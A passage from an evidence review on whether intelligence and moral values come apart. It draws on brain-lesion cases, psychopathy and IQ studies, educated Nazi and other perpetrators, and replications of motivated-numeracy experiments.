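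Both also failed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. This limits what the cases can show about the orthogonality thesis, since planning is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

Two patients are also a very small sample. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which brain damage earlier in life did less harm to cognition but more to social and moral reasoning. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied a larger group of patients with early damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) prefrontal cortex. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for personal gain. Patients with similar damage from adulthood rejected selfish rule-breaking as firmly as healthy people did.

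### Brain damage in adulthood

The best-known patient with damage acquired in adulthood is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) summarises his history. He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Two years after surgeons removed it, his verbal IQ was 120 and his non-verbal IQ 108, but he was struggling in daily life. He put his savings into a business with a man his employer had fired, and lost everything. He went on to lose several jobs and two marriages, and could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair.

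EVR could still say what people ought to do. In one test question, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a patient who once resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man, not to judge him. Unlike the patients with early damage, EVR had spent decades learning and using such rules before his illness. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that people with later damage may be able to compensate by drawing on their earlier experience.

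EVR did little that was immoral. Loring and Meador describe his manners and temper as appropriate, and Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. His case is therefore better evidence that a high IQ can coexist with terrible judgement about one's own life than that moral knowledge can exist without moral motivation.

Brain damage in adulthood can also affect moral judgement itself. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* that patients were unusually lenient towards people who had tried and failed to harm someone, for example by giving them a harmless substance in the belief that it was poison. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, patients with this damage are more willing than others to harm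 one person to benefit several. They can recite familiar rules but seem to lack some of the emotional reactions that shape other people's judgements of harm.

A large loss of frontal tissue does not always damage conduct. Loring and Meador describe an older case, KM, who fractured his skull at 16 and became epileptic, violent and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes. KM became pleasant and considerate, apparently because the scarred tissue had done more harm than its removal did. His IQ score also rose from 83 to 94, though he took a different version of the test the second time.

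### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which about 25 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7, comes closest to the reverse pattern. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of roughly 55 to 60, and many are strikingly warm and eager to talk to strangers. When an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee in a study by Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan, children with Williams syndrome showed more concern than children with another genetic condition that lowers IQ. Andreia Santos and colleagues (2010) found that children with the syndrome did not show the usual preference for their own race, although they held ordinary gender stereotypes.

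The warmth of these children shows that a person can respond strongly to other people's feelings without a high IQ, but it is weaker evidence of good moral values. Many people with the syndrome have little fear of strangers, which could explain both their friendliness and their lack of racial bias. A person can also be friendly without being fair or honest, and researchers have studied friendliness much more than those traits.

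Deborah Fidler and colleagues (2007) found another gap between sympathy and help. An experimenter tasted two foods, showed delight at one and disgust at the other, and then asked the child for some food. The 23 children with Williams syndrome copied her expressions more than the 30 children with other developmental disabilities did, but they were no better at giving her the food she liked. Helping people requires working out what they want, which takes some intelligence however much one cares. So the double dissociation is between intelligence and warmth, and it doesn't clearly extend to moral conduct.

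### IQ in diagnosed psychopathy

Brain injuries like these are rare, but psychiatrists have studied thousands of people with psychopathic traits. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which shaped the modern diagnosis, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the typical features of a psychopath. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues tested this in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (2019) by pooling 94 studies of 46,784 people, including prisoners and psychiatric patients.

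The overall correlation between psychopathy and IQ was −0.07, almost the same as in Michels's review, so the intelligent psychopath Cleckley described is not typical. The correlation with IQ was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mostly from a history of bad behaviour, and about the same for conduct disorder, its childhood counterpart.

Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also divided psychopathy into four facets. I calculated the last column of the table to check their figures. Full IQ combines verbal and non-verbal scores, which correlate at about 0.7, so its correlation with a facet should be roughly the sum of that facet's correlations with verbal and non-verbal IQ, divided by √(2 + 2 × 0.7).

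| Facet | Full IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ | Full IQ expected from the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, lying, manipulation) | 0.14 | −0.03* | 0.05* | 0.01 |
| Affective (callousness, lack of remorse) | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Lifestyle (impulsive, irresponsible) | −0.05* | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Antisocial (early and persistent offending) | −0.12* | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.21 |

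\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Only the affective figures are consistent across columns. The others presumably differ because each column draws on a different set of studies. The verbal and non-verbal results do not support reading the interpersonal figure of 0.14 as a sign that manipulative people are slightly more intelligent than average.

The affective facet matters most here because it is the closest measure in these data of a lack of concern for others. Its correlation of −0.16 with intelligence means that the more intelligent of two people would be the more callous about 45% of the time. This is better evidence of a link between intelligence and concern than anything in the personality questionnaires. But assessors usually judge remorse partly from an interview, and an articulate prisoner may express it more convincingly. The results also varied widely between studies.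 For psychopathy as a whole, the correlation was −0.19 among women and close to zero among men.

Case reports do not show how common psychopathy is at different IQs, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If the most psychopathic 1% of people count as psychopaths, and psychopathy and IQ are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.07, then about 10 in every 1,000 people with an IQ of 100 would be psychopaths, compared with about 7 in every 1,000 with an IQ of 130. Highly intelligent psychopaths are rare mainly because both high intelligence and psychopathy are rare.

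### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

An intelligent psychopath might fail to understand morality, or might understand it but not care. Railton's argument, mentioned at the start, depends on the first possibility, because better learning could correct a failure to understand.

The psychologist James Blair (1995) tested whether psychopaths make a distinction that most children grasp before they start school. Children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not make the distinction, and they referred less often to the victim's welfare.

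Blair had predicted that they would mistake hitting for a mere breach of the rules, but they instead treated talking in class as seriously wrong, whatever the teacher said. He suggested that they wanted to show how much they had reformed. If so, they may have understood the difference between moral wrongs and breaches of the rules but hidden that they did.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) made that strategy useless by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule, and asking them to pick out which. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores, although some facets of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ. This is good evidence that psychopaths can tell what society considers immoral. But an atheist can also say which acts a church counts as sins, so correct answers do not show that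 the prisoners themselves thought the acts were wrong.

*Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, by Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010), found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. But the study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found that people with more psychopathic traits judge and reason somewhat differently about moral problems, but the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.2.

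The philosopher Victor Kumar (2016) argues that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. He says that people who judge something morally wrong normally treat it as serious, as wrong everywhere, and as wrong whatever any authority says. A person can treat an act in some of these ways but not others, so the question of whether psychopaths make moral judgements may not have a yes-or-no answer. I think this account fits the evidence best. It also means that psychopaths are not a clear example of people who have full moral knowledge but lack moral motivation, since both seem to be weak in them.

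### Conscience and practical judgement

Normal IQ scores in people without remorse are strong evidence that moral motivation does not come from general intelligence alone. But many of these people also look after their own interests badly, which suggests that conscience and practical judgement depend on some of the same brain systems.

Experiments with psychopaths suggest what that machinery might be. Joseph Newman and colleagues (1987) had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of winning fell steadily from 90% to zero, so a sensible player would stop about halfway. Psychopaths kept playing longer than other prisoners and lost more money. Niels Birbaumer and colleagues (2005) repeatedly showed psychopaths a face just before causing them pain. The psychopaths could say which face came before the pain, but unlike other people, they did not sweat when they saw it, which suggests that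 they lacked the feeling that normally goes with that knowledge.

Someone who learns little from painful experience could easily become both reckless and unkind. Children normally learn to dread punishment and to feel bad when another child cries, and weak emotional learning could interfere with both. If this is right, conscience depends on a kind of learning that IQ tests hardly measure.

However, the link between callousness and bad judgement may be weaker than it looks. In Newman's game, psychopaths played as well as other prisoners when they had to wait five seconds after each card and could see their recent results, so they could learn from their losses when made to stop and look. The way researchers choose subjects also exaggerates the link. EVR and Anderson's patients came to researchers' attention partly because their lives had gone wrong, and most studies of psychopaths recruit in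 prisons. A callous person with excellent judgement is less likely to end up in either group. Finding out whether callousness can exist alongside good judgement therefore also requires studying people who did great harm while their own careers went well.

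## Historical records of educated and intelligent perpetrators

Many of the officials who organised the Nazis' crimes had successful careers until Germany lost the war. They planned ahead, ran large offices and won promotion, which people with frontal lobe damage often cannot do. Their test scores and university records are therefore some of the best evidence on whether someone can have good practical judgement and still be extremely cruel. But the regime had picked these men for important jobs, so their records are poor evidence of how intelligence and cruelty are related in people generally.

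### The Nuremberg intelligence tests

Gustave Gilbert, an American who spoke fluent German, was the prison psychologist at Nuremberg when the Allies tried the surviving Nazi leaders there in 1945 and 1946. *Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1947) records his conversations with the prisoners. He also gave 21 of them his own translation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard American IQ test.

The Nazi defendants tested at Nuremberg had an average IQ score of 128. According to The Vintage News (2016), scores of 128 and above counted as "very superior" on the test, a band that held about 2.2% of the population. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, once Hitler's economics minister, had the highest score, 143. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, scored 138, as did Admiral Karl Dönitz, whose score appears in the online archive Famous Trials. Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*,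 had the lowest score, 106, which was still slightly above average.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Gilbert left out the sections on vocabulary and general knowledge because they depended too much on American culture, and he had only American norms for the rest. According to the Paris Review, he had little experience of diagnostic testing, since he had trained in social psychology. IQ is also relative to age, so Schacht's 143 at 68 doesn't mean he solved more problems than a man of 40 who scored 130. But these faults could hardly make an average group score this high. Even if every score were ten points too high, the defendants would still have averaged 118, above roughly 88% of people.

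There is no sign that the cleverest men in the group were the worst. The eleven sentenced to death had an average IQ of 126, and the other ten, including three who were acquitted, averaged 131, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sentences are also a rough measure of guilt, because an able defendant may put up a better defence. For example, Albert Speer (128), the armaments minister, demanded forced labourers for his factories, and Fritz Sauckel (118) rounded them up. Sauckel was hanged, while Speer, who made a good impression in court, got twenty years in prison.

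### Degrees and doctorates

Nobody gave IQ tests to the much larger group of officials below these leaders, but historians know a lot about their schooling. Only a few per cent of young Germans went to university in the 1920s, so a degree is some evidence of ability, though also of parents who could pay.

The Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), which combined the Gestapo, the criminal police and the SS intelligence service, organised much of the Holocaust. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders. *Alexander Arndt on Generation des Unbedingten* (Arndt, 2007), a review of Wildt's book, reports that two-thirds had attended university and that "50 percent received doctorates". That would be about 110 men if the percentage refers to all the leaders, or about 74 if it refers only to those who attended university. Most were better educated than their parents, which suggests talent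 or ambition more than family privilege. Law was the most common subject, but 22% had studied humanities such as history and literature.

Many of these men led the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union and shot Jews and other civilians. *Generation des Unbedingten* (Behrends, 2003), another review of Wildt's book, describes how the lawyer Erich Ehrlinger took up a gun himself at Babyn Yar and elsewhere. Two of the first four Einsatzgruppen commanders had doctorates, and one of them, Otto Rasch, had two. The judgment in the Einsatzgruppen case (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for NMT 9*) also covers Ernst Biberstein, a former Protestant pastor. He admitted attending executions but offered the victims no religious comfort, because he assumed that they were atheists.

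In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at a villa on Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten of them had been to university and eight held doctorates. They warn that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had not finished high school.

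| Group | People | Attended university | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSHA leaders | 221 | about 147 | about 74 or 110 |
| Leading officers of Einsatzgruppe A | 17 | at least 11 | 9 |
| Wannsee participants | 15 | 10 | 8 |

The law degrees held by participants in the Wannsee meeting partly reflect how the German civil service recruited. Most participants were senior civil servants and police officials, and the higher civil service recruited mainly lawyers under every government. *Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger, 1936*, from the House of the Wannsee Conference, describes one of these civil servants, who already held a high position in the Ministry of Justice under the democratic Weimar Republic.

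Christian Ingrao's *Believe and Destroy* follows eighty more SS men, among them economists, linguists, philosophers and geographers. Droumpouki, in *Believe and Destroy*, calls some of them "brilliant minds". All eighty had degrees because Ingrao chose to study graduates, so his book shows what educated SS men did but not how common they were in the SS.

Figures for a whole profession avoid this problem. The historian Michael Kater found that about 45% of German physicians joined the Nazi Party. The party had around 8 million members by the end of the war, or one in ten Germans. Most were adult men, as were most doctors, and by a rough estimate the party enrolled a quarter of adult men. Doctors therefore seem to have joined at nearly twice the rate of comparable Germans. This is evidence that a demanding education did not keep people out of the party. It doesn't show that intelligence made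 them more likely to join, because doctors also had a good deal to gain. Membership helped a medical career, and the regime drove out Jewish doctors, whose patients and posts then went to others.

### Were academic Nazis "mostly mediocrities"?

Scott Aaronson thinks that knowledge usually improves people's goals. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he accepts that some professors were Nazis but says they were "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He mentions the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

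The Nazis did promote some mediocre people. When the theoretical physicist Arnold Sommerfeld retired from his chair in Munich, many physicists expected Heisenberg to succeed him. Supporters of "German physics", a movement that rejected relativity as Jewish, campaigned against Heisenberg, and in 1939 the chair went to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer with no standing in theoretical physics.

However, the leaders of that movement, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, had both won the Nobel Prize. At the end of 1933 there were five living German physics laureates without Jewish ancestry, and these two were committed Nazis. The other three were Planck, Heisenberg and Max von Laue. Aaronson is right about the resentment, since Lenard and Stark were both bitter about Einstein's fame, but they were not second-rate. Heisenberg, one of Aaronson's exceptions, never joined the party, although he worked on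 the regime's nuclear programme.

Other fields have distinguished examples too. Oswald Teichmüller, whose ideas are still central to a branch of geometry, led the student boycott that forced the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau out of his Göttingen lecture hall. The chemist Adolf Butenandt and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz were Nazi Party members who won Nobel Prizes, Lorenz long after the war.

Such names aren't enough to test Aaronson's claim. Most academics are mediocre compared with Planck and Hilbert, so the academics who disliked Hitler were probably mostly mediocrities too. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of first-rate scholars who became Nazis with the share of ordinary scholars who did. The five laureates allow a comparison of this kind, but there are far too few of them.

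The comparison would also have to leave out Jewish scholars. Aaronson contrasts the German academics with the brilliant scientists who worked for the Allies, many of whom were Jewish. The Nazis dismissed Jewish academics and would not have let them join the party, so their absence from it is not evidence that intelligent people found its ideas repellent.

The record of German students makes it harder to defend the claim that intelligence leads to better moral values. Nazi students took control of the national student federation in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power and when most German voters still supported other parties. The students came mostly from conservative middle-class homes and faced a terrible job market, which may explain much of their support for the Nazis, but they were surely no less intelligent than the public as a whole.

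Most leaders of the RSHA, by contrast, were not academics. Eugen Kogon, a survivor of Buchenwald, wrote in 1946 that SS men were frustrated people who had failed at everything else. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the RSHA, did join the SS after failing to establish himself elsewhere. But *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's summary of Wildt's project, rejects Kogon's picture for the RSHA leadership as a whole and places these men within Germany's normal bourgeois elite. Yad Vashem's review *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred* likewise describes them as unusually capable. The record contains too many able Nazis for mediocrity to explain the attraction to Nazism. The most intelligent Germans may still have been somewhat less attracted to it than average ones, but the record contains no good evidence that they were.

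### Clever leaders and ordinary killers

Any large organisation tends to promote capable people, whatever its purpose. Renée Adams and colleagues (2018) looked up the military test scores of Swedish chief executives and found that the typical head of a large company had scored higher than about 83% of men. High intelligence among an organisation's leaders therefore doesn't show that intelligence makes people favour its aims.

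The same process can produce clever leaders in a murderous regime even if clever people are less willing than others to commit murder. Suppose that the people willing to take part have an average IQ of 95. The regime promotes the most suitable 1 in 10,000 of them, and suitability, which also includes things like ambition and loyalty, correlates 0.5 with IQ. On a bell curve, the top 1 in 10,000 lie on average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the leaders' average IQ will be

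95 + 0.5 × 3.96 × 15 = 125.

That is close to the Nuremberg average, even though in this example intelligence makes people less likely to take part. The Nuremberg scores are therefore compatible with a positive relation between intelligence and cruelty, a negative one or none.

If selection explains the leaders' scores, the people who carried out their orders should look much more ordinary. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* describes a German police battalion that shot at least 38,000 Jews in Poland. Its members were middle-aged, mostly working-class men with little schooling, and Browning attributes much of what they did to obedience and pressure from their comrades. *The Banality of Intellect* (Mieszkowski, 2013) contrasts them with Ingrao's graduates.

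Rwanda provides better data, because hundreds of thousands of people took part in the genocide of 1994. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted men who had confessed, and found that they had about as much schooling as adult Rwandan men in general, most of whom had a few years of primary school. His sample leaves out men who denied their crimes or escaped arrest, and schooling is a crude guide to ability in a country where most families were poor farmers. Still, educated men do not seem to have been clearly more or less willing to kill than uneducated men. Omar McDoom mapped one Rwandan community and found that men were more likely to take part if they lived near other participants or shared a house with one. As in Germany, the organisers were better educated than the men they led, and included officials, army officers and businessmen.

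The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million people, also had educated leaders. Several had studied in Paris. Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had a French doctorate in economics, while Pol Pot, who held the real power, had lost his scholarship after failing his exams in radio electronics. Most of their soldiers were young peasants. The leaders treated education as a reason for suspicion and had many teachers and doctors killed. The Einsatzgruppen had also murdered members of Poland's educated elite in 1939.

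### Engineers in violent Islamist groups

Lists of clever villains, such as Armstrong's, omit the number of equally clever people who did nothing of the kind. Sorvillo (2015), in *Believe & Destroy*, similarly complains that Ingrao explains his subjects' Nazism largely by their experience of the First World War without making clear why other people with similar experiences turned out differently.

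The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, in research that became their book *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). In the first version of the data, 69% of the 284 people whose education was known had attended university, a far higher share than in the surrounding population. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, several times the share expected from the number of engineers among male graduates.

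Engineering was among the hardest courses to get into in these countries, but medicine was just as selective, and doctors were much less overrepresented among extremists. Ability alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the number of engineers. Gambetta and Hertog propose two other causes. Many engineers could not find work that matched their qualifications, and the subject may appeal to people who dislike ambiguity and want clear, orderly answers. Engineers were also common in far-right groups but rare in far-left ones, which is hard to explain by ability or bomb-making skills.

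Selection could also explain why so many of the militants had been to university. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2005) modelled a terrorist group that has more volunteers than it needs. In his model, people with poor prospects are the most likely to volunteer, but the group accepts only the most competent, so its terrorists are better educated than the population they come from. Anyone studying only the attackers would then get the wrong impression of who supports violence. Biographical records add to the problem because journalists and courts write more about leaders than about followers.

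### How ability increases harm

Terrorist groups have good reason to be selective about whom they send on attacks. Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi (2007) found that among Palestinian suicide bombers who attacked Israeli targets between 2000 and 2005, older and better educated bombers killed more people and were less likely to fail or be caught. Part of the difference arose because their organisations gave them more important targets, which suggests that the organisers expected them to do better.

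The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo deliberately recruited scientists. Its chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba and worked out how to make the nerve gas sarin, which the group released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. At least 13 people died and thousands needed treatment. The sarin was impure because the group had made it in a hurry, which probably saved many lives. The group had also spent years trying to make biological weapons under Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student at Kyoto University. That programme killed nobody, partly because the anthrax Endo's team sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood was a harmless strain used for vaccines. The members were equally intent on killing in both projects, and the number of deaths depended on their skill.

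Administrative skill can do far more damage than scientific skill. Earl's *The Nuremberg SS-Einsatzgruppen Trial, 1945-1958* describes how commanders solved the practical problems of mass murder. Shooting women and children at close range put a heavy strain on the killers, and some drank or broke down. Otto Ohlendorf, a trained economist who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, had his men fire together from a distance so that none would feel individually responsible. His unit killed about 90,000 people in a year. Earl reports that the four Einsatzgruppen and their reinforcements murdered an average of 100,000 people a month from July 1941 to July 1942.

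Hitler could not have run a police force or a railway timetable himself, so he needed many competent people who would use their abilities for his purposes. The judges at Ohlendorf's trial thought that his "capabilities for harm would have been nil" without willing collaborators such as the defendants. That is an exaggeration, since he would probably have found other collaborators.

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", shows how much less harm a clever person can do alone. He scored 167 on an IQ test at school, entered Harvard at 16 and became a mathematics professor at Berkeley at 25. He later moved to a cabin in Montana, and between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. His intelligence helped him evade the FBI for 17 years, and he was arrested only after his brother recognised the ideas in his published manifesto. No organisation selected him for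 his abilities, so his case avoids that selection bias, but he is famous partly because he was so clever. He is also a doubtful example of a sound mind with bad goals, because a psychiatrist who examined him before his trial provisionally diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, though others who knew the case disputed this.

### Beliefs, careers and values

The Nazi officials are better examples than Kaczynski because most showed no obvious sign of mental illness. Jasch and Kreutzmüller say the Wannsee participants "do not at first glance appear to be evil psychopaths". After the war, most of the RSHA staff returned to ordinary life. Hans Rössner had been responsible for culture and art at the RSHA, where he tried to remove Jewish influence from German literature. He became a director at a leading publishing house, where one of his authors was the Jewish philosopher Hannah Arendt, who never learned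 about his past. Arndt thinks Rössner sincerely admired her intellect, though he kept trying to remove references to her Jewishness from her books.

Wildt argues that these men had not become democrats but no longer had an institution that let them act on their beliefs. Many of the RSHA's leaders would look law-abiding in a criminal register that covered only the years before 1933 or after 1950.

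A reputation for intelligence could protect a perpetrator. Martin Sandberger commanded one of the killing units in the Baltic and, according to Arndt, shot many people himself. After the war, respected democratic politicians campaigned for his pardon because they could not believe that such an exceptionally bright man had done these things.

The ultimate goals of such men are harder to determine. Some acted to advance their careers. Several of the Wannsee participants joined the Nazi Party only once it was securely in power, and Earl (2002) concludes that not all the defendants in the Einsatzgruppen trial killed for ideological reasons. Many harmless people also have career success as a final goal, but these men cared too little about their victims to refrain from murdering for it.

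Others seem to have believed their own claim that the Jews were waging war on Germany and that killing them was self-defence. If they were sincere, one could argue that their goal of protecting their country was fairly normal, but that they were terribly wrong about the facts. On this view, their crimes came partly from a failure of reasoning, and an even more intelligent person might have seen through the propaganda.

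This defence has two problems. First, protecting Germany could justify shooting small children only if their lives counted for almost nothing, and that is a matter of values. Heydrich also warned his men against being "too objective and too humane", which suggests that he saw both honest thinking and pity as threats to the project. Second, many of these men did not lack information or intelligence. The SS intellectuals had spent the 1930s reading the works of their supposed enemies, and Mieszkowski points out that they should have been better able than ordinary soldiers to resist the propaganda, especially since they had helped to write it.

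## Experiments on whether intelligent people reason in defence of their own side

The SS intellectuals may have been engaged in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they already favoured. If people do this habitually, greater ability might just make them better at defending the values they already have. A clever person can find the flaw in an opponent's study and overlook the same flaw in a study they like. If this is right, the most intelligent people on opposite sides of a question should disagree more than other people do, even when everyone has seen the same evidence.

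### A table with a tempting wrong answer

To test whether intelligent people reason in defence of their own side, Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of results from an invented experiment (*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, 2017). In one version, researchers had given a new cream to some patients with a skin rash but not to others. Participants had to use the table's four numbers to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The same numbers appear in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

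| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants did not see the last column, and without it most people compare 223 with the 75 beside it, or with the 107 below it, and conclude that the cream works. The first comparison leaves out how often rashes clear up without the cream, and the second does not account for many more patients having used the cream than gone without it. The correct comparison is between the shares of patients who improved. These were 223/(223 + 75), or 75%, with the cream and 107/(107 + 21), or 84%, without it, so patients who used the cream did worse.

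Other participants saw the same four numbers with political labels. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime fell from cities where it rose. The tempting answer was that the ban reduces crime, which liberals tend to believe, and the correct answer was that it increases crime, which conservatives tend to believe. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which made the liberal answer correct and the conservative one tempting. Each person saw only one version.

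The researchers used nine questions, including the bat-and-ball problem, to measure numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason carefully with numbers. Numeracy overlaps with general intelligence but is narrower and depends partly on whether a person bothers to check their first answer.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly with the skin cream labels, but only 57% did with the gun labels.

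Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much politics mattered at two levels of numeracy. At a score of three out of nine on the numeracy test, people whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people on the other side. At a score of seven, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so it could have been as small as 4 points.

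The next table shows how many percentage points more likely the highly numerate were than the less numerate to find the correct answer.

| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

So the gap grew because numerate people did better when they liked the correct answer. There is no sign that they did worse than others when they disliked it. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people work through the table only when they dislike the tempting answer, and otherwise accept it.

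They also argue that this can be rational for the individual. One person's opinion on gun control has no effect on the law, but a person whose opinion goes against their group's can lose friends or even work. The bias should therefore appear only on the few factual questions where people's answers have come to signal which group they belong to. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure infections, for example.

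Earlier evidence suggested that the pattern was not limited to reasoning about numbers. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave people the cognitive reflection test. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. Participants tended to rate the test as more valid when told that their own side scored higher, and this difference was largest among those who had scored highest themselves.

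### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the widening gap. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives a striking result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists their experiment among those that did not find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count its result as mixed.

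Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration. Participants' outlooks affected how they read the data, but the highly numerate were no more polarised than the rest. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines and, surprisingly, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. Because the experiment found no partisan bias, it provides little evidence about whether ability increases such bias.

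Kahan and Peters pointed out that the samples in the early failures were often small and did not represent the American public. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel that represents the US population, and one of the original authors confirmed that it was suitable. Each of the 2,355 participants saw one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes), with the same numbers as in the original table.

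People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the experiment detected a bias. But numeracy helped about as much when the correct answer did not suit their politics (a coefficient of 0.110) as when it did (0.111). If numerate people had stopped thinking once they saw an answer they liked, the first coefficient should have been much smaller than the second.

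On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. Politics made a difference of 19 points among people below the median for numeracy and only 2 points among people above it. These results do not show that numeracy reduces bias about guns, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant and only about 470 people saw this topic.

Stagnaro and colleagues also list the earlier attempts by independent teams to reproduce the original finding. One, an Australian study of climate change, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. This count ignores the quality of each study, but the six failures include the largest test with a representative sample. Nobody seems to have combined the experiments in a meta-analysis, and researchers still describe the evidence as conflicting. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*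 (2024) cites some studies in which numerate people favoured their existing attitudes more, some in which they favoured them less, and some with no clear difference.

Two parts of the original result have held up fairly well. Numerate people read the table better, and people of all abilities usually read it better when they like what it shows. The claim that greater ability makes the bias worse has not held up.

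### Educated people disagree more about evolution and the Big Bang

Surveys seem to give the hypothesis more support. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a national American survey to study beliefs about six subjects. Liberals and conservatives with more education differed more about stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. For example, each step to the right on the scale of conservatism went with lower odds of accepting evolution, and the odds fell by a further 24% per step among people with a science education.

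Concern about climate change was also more polarised among people who knew more science, though this result comes from only 141 respondents. Education did not widen disagreement about nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which are also controversial but have not become part of the conflict between the parties. This contrast fits Kahan's idea of badges.

But a survey cannot show how the disagreement arose. Drummond and Fischhoff note that polarisation is also greater among people who merely believe they know a lot about science. Skill at defending a position can hardly explain that, but overconfidence could. Educated people may also have heard more of what their own side says. If intelligent students absorb the views around them faster, as the Minnesota study of political attitudes suggested, bright conservatives and bright liberals will come to disagree more because they learn from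 different people.

Knowledgeable people can be more polarised without being wrong more often. Respondents with higher scores on a science test were more likely overall to accept the Big Bang and human evolution. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres found only weak evidence that ability widens partisan disagreement about science. They recommend that teachers concentrate on basic science and critical thinking.

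The same seems to be true of political news. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, showed real and false headlines to 1,973 Americans in two studies. If reflective people mainly used their ability to defend their side, they would have been more likely than others to believe false headlines that helped it, but the studies found no evidence of this.

### How different beliefs can look like motivated reasoning

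Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and Ben Tappin have also questioned what the original experiments measured. Liberals and conservatives differ not only in what they want but in what they already believe about the facts, partly because they have seen different information. A table that goes against a person's politics therefore usually goes against their factual beliefs too. People examine surprising results more carefully even when they have no stake in them, as when someone adds up a restaurant bill for two, gets £900 and checks the sum again.

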